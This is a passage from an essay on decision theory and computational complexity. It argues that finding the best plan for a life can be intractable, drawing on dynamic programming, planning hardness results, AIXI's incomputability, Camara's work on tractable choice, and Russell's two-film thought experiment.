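The first premise holds even for someone who makes one yes-or-no decision a day. The second premise is much weaker, because people regularly find the right option among a vast number without listing them. A deck of cards has about 8×10⁶⁷ possible orders, and the ultimate laptop would need 4.7 billion years to list them all. But someone who sorts the deck by sliding each card into its place among those already sorted needs at most 1,326 comparisons between two cards.

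Finding the fastest route works in a similar way. A driver who crosses a city of 100 by 100 blocks, going only east or north, has about 9×10⁵⁸ possible routes, which the ultimate laptop would take five years to check. But she can enter any junction only from the west or south. If she knows the fastest times to the junctions just west and south of it, she can add the time for the last block to each and keep the smaller total. She finds the fastest route after 10,000 such comparisons by working outwards from her starting point.

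### Dynamic programming

The driver is using dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. The method solves each small part of a problem once and reuses the answer. It also applies to planning a life.

Suppose the student has graduated and must decide, in each of the next twelve years, whether to live in her home town or in the city. A year in town is always worth 5 to her, the value of a year in the city varies, and each move subtracts 3 from her total. She starts in town. For each year, the last two columns of the table give the best total she can still collect from then to the end, depending on where she is living when the year begins.

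| Year | Worth of this year in the city | Best total from here, starting in town | Best total from here, starting in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 66 | not needed |
| 2 | 6 | 61 | 64 |
| 3 | 9 | 55 | 58 |
| 4 | 9 | 48 | 49 |
| 5 | 3 | 43 | 40 |
| 6 | 2 | 38 | 36 |
| 7 | 6 | 33 | 34 |
| 8 | 7 | 28 | 28 |
| 9 | 2 | 23 | 21 |
| 10 | 3 | 18 | 19 |
| 11 | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| 12 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

She fills in the table from the bottom. If she is in town when year 12 begins, she can stay for 5 or move for 7 − 3 = 4, so the best total is 5. If she is in town when year 11 begins, staying gives her 5 now and 5 later, for a total of 10. Moving gives her 9 − 3 now and 7 later, for a total of 13, so she should move. Once she has filled in the table back to year 1, she can read the best plan from the top: one year in town, three in the city, six in town and the last two in the city, for a total of 66.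 She moves in year 2, even though this makes that year worse, because she gains more over the next two years.

Twelve yearly choices allow 4,096 sequences of actions, so comparing them all would take 4,095 comparisons between totals. Filling in the table takes 23 comparisons and 45 additions and subtractions. If the student made this choice every day for eighty years, she would have about 10⁸⁸⁰⁰ possible lives, but a phone could fill in the longer table in less than a second, using about 117,000 additions and subtractions and 58,000 comparisons.

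The method works because the student's past affects what she can still achieve only through where she lives now. It also requires the value of her life to be the sum of separate values for each year, which not everyone's preferences allow. The method still works when an action could have several results. She uses the expected value of the best totals that would follow, and the table then gives her the best policy.

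### An easy problem with too many situations

Some problems are easy even though they involve too many possible situations for dynamic programming to work through. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, describes a table with 300 numbered blocks and a panel with a button for each. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the matching block. The player earns $100 if the arm succeeds. Each block has an even chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only a tenth of the time. The player has 300 chances to push a button and may pay $1 between pushes to see which blocks are left.

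Each of the 300 blocks is on or off the table and greasy or clean, so the blocks have 2⁶⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 4×10¹⁸⁰. Because the player can't see the grease, she has to rely on probabilities, and Pollock counts more than 10⁷⁴⁴ states of belief that she might reach. No machine could even write down a policy with an entry for each of them. Yet everyone Pollock has given the problem to has immediately found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look.

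A short calculation confirms that they are right. The first push of any button succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth $55 − $2 = $53 on average. After that, the button's block is either gone or greasy, so another push is worth at most $10 − $2 = $8. Since there are as many fresh buttons as chances to push, no plan can earn more than 300 × $53 = $15,900 on average, and looking only costs money. The player can push the buttons in about 10⁶¹⁴ orders, all equally good, and she doesn't have to compare them.

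Dividing the problem carelessly would give the wrong answer. If there were only one block on the table, the best policy would be to push it, look, and push again if it was still there. Pollock argues that the planning programs of his time could not solve the full problem by working through its states, though he leaves open whether a cleverer version could.

### How computer scientists measure difficulty

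Since a huge number of options alone doesn't make a choice hard, the second premise should instead be a claim about every possible method. Complexity theory supplies such claims. It studies how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the problem, usually in the worst case. For a problem of size 200, a method that takes n³ steps needs eight million, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 1.6×10⁶⁰, which would take the ultimate laptop 94 years.

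Complexity theorists usually work with yes-or-no questions. As Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), explain, one can turn a search for the best policy into such a question by asking whether any policy has an expected value of at least some threshold. Finding the best policy can't be easier than answering this. Five classes of question matter here:

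- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. These are the tractable ones.
- NP contains the questions where a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check that quickly. Cherniak's question of whether a set of beliefs is consistent belongs here, because one line of the truth table on which they are all true settles the matter.
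- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the questions that a computer can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than 2 raised to a fixed power of the size.
- NEXP contains the questions where a computer can check a proof of "yes" in that many steps. The proof itself may be exponentially long.

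Each class includes all those before it. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXP, and therefore than NEXP. Bernstein and colleagues report that most complexity theorists strongly believe P and NP also differ, but that nobody has proved this, or even that P differs from PSPACE.

A problem is hard for a class if a computer can quickly translate every question in the class into an instance of that problem. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. A fast method for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

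### What makes planning harder

Planning problems range from tractable to unsolvable by any program. The table shows how their difficulty depends on what the agent can see, how the problem is described and whether there is a deadline.

| Planning problem | Difficulty | Is it intractable? |
|---|---|---|
| Every state listed, and the agent sees which one it is in | P-complete | No |
| States described by facts, with no chance involved | PSPACE-complete | Yes, if P and PSPACE differ |
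| Every state listed, but the agent sees only part, with a deadline | PSPACE-complete | Yes, if P and PSPACE differ |
| Several agents with separate observations, with a deadline | NEXP-complete | Yes |
| One agent that sees only part, with no deadline | Undecidable | No program can always solve it |

The student's choice between town and city is a small Markov decision process, a problem in which an agent always knows its current state and each action leads to other states with known probabilities. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), prove that finding the best policy is P-complete. The problem is therefore tractable, although splitting the work among many processors probably can't speed it up greatly.

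The difficulty is measured against the number of states, though, and that number doubles with each yes-or-no fact used to describe a person's circumstances, such as whether she has a job or lives abroad. Thirty such facts distinguish more than a billion states. Littman et al. (1995) therefore argue in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that large problems still need better practical methods, even though they count as easy in theory.

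Planners usually avoid listing every state by describing the facts and what each action does to them. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studies a simple language of this kind. Each action has conditions that must hold before the agent can take it and conditions that it makes true or false. The agent knows exactly where it starts and what each action will do. Even so, deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete.

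A choice can be hard because a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. Suppose there are forty switches, all off. A switch can be turned on only when every switch before it is on, and turning it on turns all of those off. The switches then count in binary, so turning all forty on takes 2⁴⁰ − 1 steps, or about 1.1 trillion. At one step a second, that would take nearly 35,000 years.

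A computer can still decide whether such a plan exists without using much memory. To check whether a plan of up to a trillion steps leads from one state to another, it tries every state as a possible midpoint and checks each half the same way. It never has to store more than about forty midpoints at once, but it may take an enormous amount of time. Bylander also shows that any program that needs only a modest amount of memory can be turned into a planning problem, in which the conditions record what is in the memory and each action carries out one step of the program. A fast general method of planning would therefore let us quickly predict the outcome of every such program, including those that run for an exponentially long time.

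Planning becomes easier only when the actions are severely restricted. If no action can make a condition false, no plan needs more steps than there are conditions, and the problem drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete. If every action changes only one condition and never depends on a condition being false, the problem becomes tractable. Bylander's example is a slightly modified version of stacking blocks, in which a planner can always take all the stacks apart and then build the new ones from the bottom.

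The best plan can be hard to find even when a workable plan is obvious. Suppose a person can do her errands in any order and each one ticks three items off her list. She can finish the list by doing every errand, but finding the fewest errands that cover the list is NP-complete.

### Hidden facts, other agents and no deadline

In a partially observed problem, the agent cannot see the state directly. If the student hears only rumours about the firm's finances, her best action may depend on every rumour she has heard so far, and each new one multiplies the number of possible histories. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that planning up to a deadline in such problems is PSPACE-complete, even when the problem's description lists every state. Again, a computer can save memory by following one possible future at a time.

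Without a deadline, some problems of this kind are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every case correctly and always stop, even with unlimited computing time. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in 1999, as Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) report in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. There is no final step to work backwards from, and the agent's probabilities can take infinitely many values. This result concerns idealised agents more than people, because a person can safely assume that she will die within 150 years.

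Other agents make the choice harder in a different way, even if they all want the same thing. Bernstein and colleagues study two agents who share a goal but receive separate observations. Neither knows what the other has seen, so neither can predict what the other will do unless they have agreed on both policies in advance. Finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-complete, even when the time horizon is short.

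The proof uses the problem of tiling a square floor, given rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Only the floor's width is given, in binary, so a few dozen digits can describe a floor with more squares than anyone could list. Each agent privately learns one location and has to name a tile for it. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have already agreed on a correct tiling of the whole floor. This result doesn't depend on any conjecture. It wouldn't apply to a couple who could instantly tell each other everything, because they could plan as one agent.

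### A perfectly rational agent that no computer can run

In all of these problems, the agent knows how its world works. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that starts without this knowledge and still acts as well as possible. It comes closest to formalising Russell's perfectly rational entity, but it maximises a reward it receives with each observation instead of satisfying its own preferences.

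Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, set out the definition. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, roughly speaking, and gives each one a positive weight, with more weight for shorter programs. These weights combine into a single prediction, ξ, of what AIXI will observe after any sequence of actions. If its lifetime has m steps, then at step t it chooses

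aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ),

where each a is an action, each e is an observation together with its reward r, each "max" picks the best next action and each Σ adds up over what AIXI might observe after it. Read from the right, this is the same backward calculation as in the student's table, carried out over every history that AIXI might have.

No program can compute AIXI's choices. Suppose one could. Then an environment could run that program to predict each of AIXI's actions. It gives a reward of 0 as long as AIXI does what the program predicts, and a reward of 1 at every step after AIXI first does something else. Since a program generates this environment, AIXI gives it some weight w above zero.

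If AIXI follows the program, it never earns any reward and gradually learns to expect none. Eventually, the value it expects from continuing falls below w. But doing something else would be worth at least w, because this environment alone would contribute that much. The program's choices are therefore not the best ones, so the program doesn't compute AIXI.

Leike and Hutter then measure how far AIXI is from being computable. A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when they have. They argue that an ideal of perfect agency should at least be limit computable, because otherwise it can't guide practical research. They show that Hutter's original version of AIXI, which has an unlimited future, is not limit computable, at least for some choices of the computer that fixes the weights.

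They trace the failure to two causes. First, when two actions are equally good, either will do, but establishing that they are exactly equal can take forever. Second, Hutter's original definition counts only futures that never end. An agent following it would choose a reward of 0.01 followed by an endless future with no further rewards over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world. AIXI becomes limit computable if all rewards count and it may choose any action within a small margin of the best. The margin can shrink towards zero over time.

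These results arise mainly because AIXI doesn't know what environment it is in. Leike and Hutter show that if an agent knows its environment, and knows that the environment will continue, a program can compute a policy arbitrarily close to the best one. They also point out that for any fixed lifetime, the best policy is a finite table, so some program prints it, though nobody would know which program that is. Their proof that AIXI is incomputable applies to a program that has to work for every lifetime.

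### From every possible life to an actual one

A better second premise would be that no feasible method finds the best policy in every world an agent might face. The hardness results support this premise, though for a single agent planning with a deadline, that support depends on the assumption that P and PSPACE differ. It follows that no physical agent can be perfectly rational in every world it might face. This is weaker than the original conclusion, because a particular person lives in only one world, and her own problem might be easy.

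A particular problem can be far easier than the worst case of its type. People immediately solve Pollock's blocks puzzle, although it is a partially observed problem with a deadline, a type that is PSPACE-complete in general. Complexity classes describe the worst case among infinitely many problems of unlimited size. Lusena and colleagues stress that fast methods will often do well on particular problems, even if nobody can guarantee that they always will.

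An actual life has most of the features that make planning hard. People see only part of their situation, depend on others whose observations they don't share, and can undo much of what they do by resigning, divorcing or moving back. This doesn't prove that any given life is hard to plan, but a life is at least as hard to plan as any problem within it whose solution would change what the person should do, and some of those problems seem hard.

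Suppose someone has lost the private key to her life savings in Bitcoin. The public key, which anyone may be able to look up, mathematically determines the private one. Savage's ideal person would already know the private key, and the best action sequence open to the owner probably includes typing it in. The best known method for finding it with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Even if each step were a single calculation, LineShine would need about five trillion years. The ultimate laptop could finish in far less than a second, and a large quantum computer could use a much faster method. So the laws of physics don't put her best life out of reach, but she can't find it with any computer that exists.

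### Whether nearly best is easier

Settling for a life nearly as good as the best does not always make the choice much easier. It does in some problems, but for partially observed ones, Lusena and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee a result within any fixed percentage of the best, unless complexity classes that most theorists think are different turn out to be the same.

Lusena and colleagues first consider agents without memory, whose action depends only on what they currently observe. They turn a logical formula into a process that leads the agent through it piece by piece. At each step the agent sees the name of a variable and has to call it true or false. Because it has no memory, it must give the same answer each time it sees the same name. It wins 200 if its answers make the whole formula true, and 1 otherwise. Now suppose a fast method guaranteed at least 1 percent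 of the best possible value. Whenever winning 200 is possible, the method would have to earn at least 2, so it would have to find a winning set of answers. It could therefore be used to decide quickly whether any given formula can be made true, which is an NP-complete problem.

By a similar argument, no fast method can always find a memoryless policy that is even as good as the average one, unless P equals NP. If the losing prize is 0 and at least one policy can win, the average policy is worth more than 0, so only a winning policy is at least as good as average. For agents that remember everything, Lusena and colleagues show that no fast method can always estimate the value of the best policy to within any fixed percentage, unless P equals PSPACE.

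Another of their proofs shows that the choice can be hard even without a prize as large as 200. It uses a long chain of tests with a single prize of 1 at the end. Suppose a formula has ten parts and no set of answers satisfies more than nine of them. Each test checks one part at random, so an agent that observes nothing has at most a 90 percent chance of passing it. Its chance of passing a hundred tests in a row is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent. If the formula were satisfiable, a perfect plan would be certain to win. A plan that gets nearly everything right may therefore be worth almost nothing in a long project that fails if any step fails.

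The problem stays hard even when the agent can see everything, if states are described by facts and outcomes depend partly on chance. Lusena and colleagues prove that getting within a fixed amount of the best value is then EXP-hard, so no fast method exists, whether or not the conjectures are true. Their proof needs rewards too large to write out in full. They note that results can differ when there is a fixed upper limit on what a plan can achieve, as there might be for a person's utility. They also cite 1996 work by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko, who found how to get within a fixed amount of the best when the goal is to reach certain states and only a limited number of states can look alike to the agent.

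Many models in cognitive science describe the mind as calculating probabilities in ways that are intractable. Cognitive scientists usually defend these models by saying that the mind only approximates the calculations. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), reply that approximating is often just as hard. For example, it is NP-hard to find the most probable explanation of some evidence, such as the combination of illnesses that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. It is also NP-hard to find an explanation that is nearly as probable, or one whose probability is above a fixed level, whichever level between 0 and 1 is chosen.

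Researchers who use approximate methods may find this hard to believe, because their programs are often fast and accurate. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the programs do well only on a subset of inputs that are easier than the general case. For instance, if the links between symptoms and illnesses are sufficiently tree-like, a computer can find the most probable explanation exactly by working through small groups of facts, much as the student works through her years. Restricting the inputs makes the problem tractable even when the answer must be exact.

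Anyone who says that people approximate the best life also has to say what in people's actual circumstances makes approximation feasible. Complexity theory offers limited help with this. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, observes that researchers know well which restrictions make exact calculation of probabilities tractable, but know less about which restrictions make approximation tractable.

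## Which preferences a limited agent can satisfy exactly

How hard a choice is depends partly on what the agent wants. If the value of a life is the sum of independent values, one for each choice, the agent can make each choice without considering the others and still reach the best total. If some choices make others better or worse, the agent has to weigh them together.

Suppose the student, now some years out of university, has four things to decide. The numbers in brackets are what each option is worth to her by itself.

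| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Home | flat in the city (6) | cottage in the country (5) |
| Transport | bicycle (4) | car (3) |
| Pet | none (2) | dog (1) |
| Work | at the office (5) | from home (4) |

If the values add up, she needs only four comparisons. She takes the first option each time, for a total of 17, without checking the 16 combinations. With 300 such choices, she would need 300 comparisons, although there would be about 2×10⁹⁰ combinations.

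Suppose that some of the second options are worth more together. The cottage is worth 1 more if she has a car, 1 more if she has a dog and 1 more if she works from home. The dog is worth 1 more if she has a car and 1 more if she works from home. Taking all four second options then gives her 13 + 5 = 18, which is the best she can do. But if she starts from the first options and changes any one, two or three of them, she never gets above 17, so she finds the best combination only if she considers changing all four at once.

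A simple test shows whether two choices interact. Counting only home and transport, she adds the value of a cottage with a car to that of a flat with a bicycle, then swaps the car and bicycle and adds again. The choices interact if the two sums differ. Under her original values, both sums are 18. With the extra value of having a car in the country, the first sum is 19.

### Many choices under risk

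In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara works out which preferences allow an agent to choose both quickly and exactly when it faces many choices. An outcome in the model is a list of numbers (x₁, …, xₙ), such as the income from each of n investments. For each number, the agent picks one lottery from a short menu, and its pick from one menu doesn't limit its picks from the others. Several lotteries can depend on the same event, so two investments might both fail in a recession. If every menu offers two lotteries, the description of the problem grows in proportion to n, while the number of possible combinations is 2ⁿ.

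Camara calls an agent's choices rational if they maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function, whether or not the agent calculates anything. He then adds an axiom that the choices must be tractable, where the size of a problem is the length of its description. The axiom restricts what the agent would choose across all possible menus, but not what it would choose from any single menu, because a program can always memorise the best answer to one problem.

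His first theorem concerns an agent that doesn't care which place on the list a number comes from, as an investor might not care which asset earned a dollar. If P and NP differ, such an agent's choices can be both rational and tractable only if its utility function is additively separable:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

The agent then behaves exactly as if it practised narrow choice bracketing, deciding on each lottery without regard to the others. Conversely, if a utility function has this form and is easy to calculate, the best choices from such menus are tractable.

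This restriction is severe for anyone who cares only about total income, because a function of the total is additively separable only if it is a straight line, which makes the agent indifferent to risk. Russell's students, who valued a billion dollars about twice as much as ten million, were far from indifferent. Ordinary caution about money is therefore enough to make the general problem intractable.

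### How lottery choices could solve a hard problem

Camara's proof turns a problem known to be hard into a set of menus. In one version, the agent can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so its utility is the largest number on the list. Given a set of conditions such as "A is true or B is false", finding the truth values that satisfy as many as possible is NP-hard, even if each condition mentions only two statements.

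Now suppose one of the conditions is selected at random. For each statement, the agent chooses between two lotteries. The "true" lottery pays one piece of fruit if making the statement true would satisfy the selected condition, and the "false" lottery pays one piece if making it false would. If the conditions are "A or B", "A or not B" and "not A or B", an agent that takes the "true" lottery for both statements is certain to win at least one piece of fruit. An agent that takes the "false" lottery for both has a two in three chance of winning any.

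Since a second piece of fruit is worthless, the agent's expected utility equals the share of conditions its choices satisfy. An agent that always picked the best lotteries would therefore solve the hard problem. For every other symmetric utility function that isn't additively separable, the cottage-and-car test finds an interaction for some pair of values. Camara uses that interaction to design lotteries whose best combination solves either the same problem or the equally hard one of satisfying as few conditions as possible.

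### Choices with only a few links

Preferences that treat different choices differently can include interactions and still be tractable. To work out how many they can include, Camara draws a dot for each choice and a line between any two that interact. He then simplifies the drawing by deleting dots, or by merging two dots that share a line, until every remaining dot has a line to every other. The largest number of dots that can remain is the drawing's Hadwiger number.

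The number is 3 for the choices about home, transport, pet and work, because every pair interacts except the car and working from home. It is 2 for the student's earlier plan, in which she chose between town and city each year, however many years she plans for. The cost of moving links each year only to the year before and the year after, so the dots form a chain.

Camara calls a utility function Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of choices, so that doubling the choices adds at most roughly a fixed amount to it. He proves that choices can be both rational and tractable only if the utility function is Hadwiger separable. He also proves that any Hadwiger separable function that is easy to calculate allows tractable choices from these menus. For these results, he lets the agent use a hint of modest length that depends only on the length of the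 description. He also assumes that, even with such hints, no program can solve a standard NP-complete problem in much less than exponential time, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

An agent with such preferences can use a form of dynamic programming that Camara calls dynamic choice bracketing. In his example, a consumer chooses where to live and what to buy. The value of each purchase depends on the city but not on her other purchases. Petrol is more useful in Los Angeles, for instance, and snow boots are more useful in Chicago. She works out the best purchases for each city, then compares the two cities. With twenty yes-or-no purchases, she needs 41 comparisons to find the best of 2,097,152 combinations.

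Few lives are likely to have such a simple structure. In *High-Dimensional Decision Theory*, an earlier version of the work, Camara (2020) points out that within a few years a person may decide whether to buy a car, where to invest, how to arrange her debts and whether to start a family. The value of each of these seemingly separate decisions depends on how her career turns out, which she cannot know. If she is cautious about her total wealth, every financial decision interacts with every other, and the Hadwiger number is as large as the number of decisions.

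### Doing better by breaking the axioms

An agent whose real preferences are intractable could still obey the expected utility axioms by acting on simpler preferences. Camara proves that an agent that does this can lose nearly everything it cares about.

Suppose an investor wants to maximise the expected square root of her total income. She has 100 decisions to make, and one of 102 equally likely futures will occur. In each decision she can buy a "lone" asset, which pays 1 in only one future, a different one for each decision, or a "crowded" asset, which pays 1 in either of the last two futures. When each decision is considered separately, the crowded asset is better because it is twice as likely to pay, but all the crowded assets pay in the same two futures.

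| What she buys | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 crowded assets | 2/102 × √100 | 0.196 |
| 100 lone assets | 100/102 × √1 | 0.980 |
| 1 crowded asset and 99 lone ones | 2/102 × √1 + 99/102 × √1 | 0.990 |

The last row shows the best she can do. If she brackets narrowly, making each decision in isolation, she buys 100 crowded assets and gets a fifth as much. With 10,000 decisions, she would get only 2 percent of the best result.

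No tractable way of choosing that obeys the axioms, including a cleverer form of bracketing, can guarantee her any fixed fraction of the best result. If her choices are tractable and obey the axioms, they fit a Hadwiger separable utility function, whose drawing has relatively few lines. Among many decisions there must then be a large group with no lines between them, and Camara builds the example from that group. The proof assumes that no fast program can solve every problem in NP, even with hints of modest length.

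A simple greedy rule does much better. The investor goes through the decisions in order, each time buying whatever adds most to her expected utility given what she already has, and ignoring any income from later decisions. She first buys a crowded asset, which adds 2/102, compared with 1/102 for a lone one. A second crowded asset would add only 2(√2 − 1)/102, or about 0.83/102, so she buys lone assets from then on and ends up with the best combination. The rule doesn't always find the best combination, but Camara shows that it guarantees at least half of the best result whenever more income is never bad and each addition matters less the more she has.

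The greedy rule breaks the axioms because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. No continuous utility function fits such choices, so an outside observer would call the investor irrational.

Camara has a further argument that relies less on measuring success by a guaranteed fraction of the best, a measure one might doubt. Given any tractable way of choosing that obeys the axioms, the investor can run it alongside the greedy rule and keep whichever result has the higher expected utility by her own standard. She then never does worse on any of these menus than she would with the axiom-obeying method alone, and on some she does far better. This combined method also breaks the axioms.

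### How much this says about people

Camara still lists the 2021 paper as a working paper, which the *Journal of Political Economy* has asked him to revise and resubmit. He answers two common objections in a later summary, *Tractable Choice*. One is that people aren't Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Camara replies that the theorems don't need them to be. If someone could make the choices he calls intractable, others could use those choices to solve problems that computer scientists have been unable to solve for decades.

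The other objection is that complexity theory focuses on the worst case. Camara imagines a program that solves 99 percent of problems in a minute but takes a year on the rest. A sensible person would stop it after a minute and settle for something reasonable. Camara agrees, but points out that her choices would be tractable but not rational, since the usual definition requires the best option every time. He thinks this definition should be more flexible.

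This reply seems right, but the theorems, like the hardness results for planning, don't show that any particular person's best life is out of reach.

People do bracket. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two choices together. Most chose a sure $240 over a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, these choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The options they rejected would have given a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose.

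But people don't bracket in the orderly way that Camara's first theorem describes. In *Analyzing Individual Bracketing Behavior in Risk Aggregation Tasks*, De Giorgi, Omar and Post (2026) had people choose between gambles for real money. Only a minority consistently considered the gambles separately or consistently together. Most did something in between that varied from choice to choice. The researchers interpret this as inconsistency rather than a rule for saving effort.

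### Savage's axioms and the "as if" defence

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, argue that intractability makes Savage's axioms themselves implausible. One axiom requires an agent to have a preference between any two acts. If each act is choosing a shopping basket, ten goods are enough to form 1,024 possible baskets and 523,776 pairs to compare. A typical American supermarket sells more than 40,000 products.

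Counting pairs proves little by itself, because someone who assigns a separate value to each of ten goods can rank any two baskets by adding up the values, without storing a list of pairs. Bossaerts and colleagues are more convincing when they reply to the common defence of Savage that people need only choose as if they maximised expected utility. They argue that if a person's choices always match the solutions to an intractable problem, she has somehow solved that problem, whatever went on in her head. Camara reasons about Turing machines in much the same way.

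Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits an agent's preferences, but not that any program could calculate it. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild offers a version of the theorem to determine when an agent's preferences fit a computable utility function. He prefers computability to tractability because it allows for the limits of real agents while remaining general enough for philosophical conclusions. Computability is a much weaker requirement than tractability, however, since a program may run for longer than the age of the universe and still count as computing the function.

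### Budgets and observed purchases

Additive preferences make choices easy only if no choice uses up resources required for another. Suppose a traveller has $10 and can buy a boat trip for $6, a concert for $5 and a museum visit for $5. The boat trip is worth 9 to her and each of the others 7. The boat trip gives her the most value per dollar, but if she buys it she can't afford anything else. She would do better to buy the other two, which are worth 14 together. This is a small case of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general but easy if prices are whole dollars and the budget isn't enormous.

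Camara reports that Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler proved in 2021 that spending a budget well can be an NP-hard problem for a consumer. Their model treats the utility of each purchase as part of the problem the consumer has to solve, instead of holding it fixed while the menu changes. They suggest that people use shortcuts such as mental accounting, setting aside separate sums for different purposes.

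A 2011 result by Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman seems to point the other way. As Camara describes it, they proved that if any utility function can explain a finite record of a consumer's purchases, then a tractable one can too, so such a record can't show that her preferences are intractable.

An older theorem by Sydney Afriat makes this less surprising, at least for goods that people can buy in any quantity. If some utility function for which more is always better explains a consumer's record of purchases, then so does a function built from one straight-line formula for each purchase. This function takes the lowest value that any of the formulas gives. A computer can quickly find the best way to spend a budget under such a function, though the function may be nothing like what the consumer really wants.

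Camara's results are consistent with this because he assumes much more knowledge of the agent. He considers what it would choose from every menu, including every choice between two lotteries. Those choices determine its utility function except for the zero point and the unit of measurement, so nobody can replace an intractable function with a tractable one that fits equally well. Echenique and his co-authors consider a limited number of purchases, without risk, which many different utility functions can explain. A person's actual choices are also a limited record, so they could not show that she had satisfied intractable preferences.

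### Evidence that is hard to interpret

In Camara's model, the agent knows the odds of every lottery. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows that a single choice between two actions can be intractable if the agent has to work out the odds from evidence. Liu's agent observes a signal and knows exactly what process produced it, as an investor might know how a company turns its accounts into a public report. But the agent is not given the probability of each signal in each state of the world.

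Liu proves that choosing the best action after every signal, for every such process, is tractable only if one action is best in every state, in which case the agent can ignore the evidence. The proof assumes that P differs from PP, a class that includes NP. A typical question in PP is whether more than half of all true/false assignments satisfy a formula. Liu describes a process that needs only two possible signals, where the signal very slightly favours one action if the answer is yes and another if it is no.

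Accepting a nearly best action doesn't help if the guarantee must hold after every signal. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is worth 8 in rain and 6 in sunshine, while leaving it at home is worth 2 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Someone who always carries it can expect at least 60 percent of the value of the best choice, whatever the signal. Liu proves that unless P equals NP, no fast deterministic rule can guarantee her more than 60 percent.

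This agent has only one choice to make, so unlike Camara's agent, it gains nothing from having additively separable preferences. But if the number of different signals is limited and the agent accepts a small chance of error, it can simulate the process many times, record which states led to which signals, and choose an action that is probably close to the best.

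## Whether people have preferences over whole lives

The calculations so far have started from known values. The student knew what a year in the city was worth to her, and Camara's agents knew how much they wanted every possible outcome. Nobody has such numbers for whole lives. If the best life is the one that best satisfies a person's preferences, she must have preferences even between lives she could never think about.

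### Two films of the future

Russell answers with the two-film thought experiment, in which a person experiences two of her possible futures in compressed form. He admits nobody could carry this out, but he thinks in many cases a clear preference would emerge long before she had seen every detail. She might not be able to predict her answer, even from a summary of both plots, but there would still be one, and it would depend on who she is now.

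On this view, a preference is a fact about how a person would respond, so people can be wrong about their own preferences. Russell imagines Harriet, who avoids durian because she is sure she would hate it. When somebody slips some into her fruit salad, she loves it.

The films would remove both factual and computational uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether one would like durian is factual, and one could reduce it by tasting the fruit or perhaps by comparing one's DNA with that of people who love it. Uncertainty about which of two Go positions is better is computational. A film of a whole life would let the viewer experience what that life is like and see how it turns out.

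Russell doesn't identify preferences with choices like Alice's between librarian and coal miner. "Librarian" covers an enormous number of lives. In some she marries a colleague, and in others the library closes after a year. Her choice depends on her guesses about which of these lives she would get and how well she would manage in it, so it is only indirect evidence of what she prefers.

However, a two-hour film of an eighty-year life has only 90 seconds for each year. Somebody has to choose what to show, and viewers might judge the life differently if they saw the funerals rather than the holidays.

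The verdict may also depend on whether the viewer judges a life by how it feels at the time or by how she remembers it. Russell describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15 degrees. The great majority chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more discomfort in total. Kahneman thinks they did so because people remember mainly the worst moment and the last one. He concludes that each person has an experiencing self and a remembering self, whose preferences conflict.

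The remembering self isn't necessarily mistaken. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success with one that begins in triumph and ends in misery. Even if both contain the same total of momentary well-being, a person may reasonably prefer the first. If she does, she can't value her life by adding up a separate value for each year, as the student did in her table.

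### From one comparison to a ranking

Ranking every possible life requires much more than comparing films of two lives. The ranking must be complete, meaning that for any two lives the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must also be transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Finally, her judgments must be stable, so that her preference between two lives doesn't depend on which others she has already seen.

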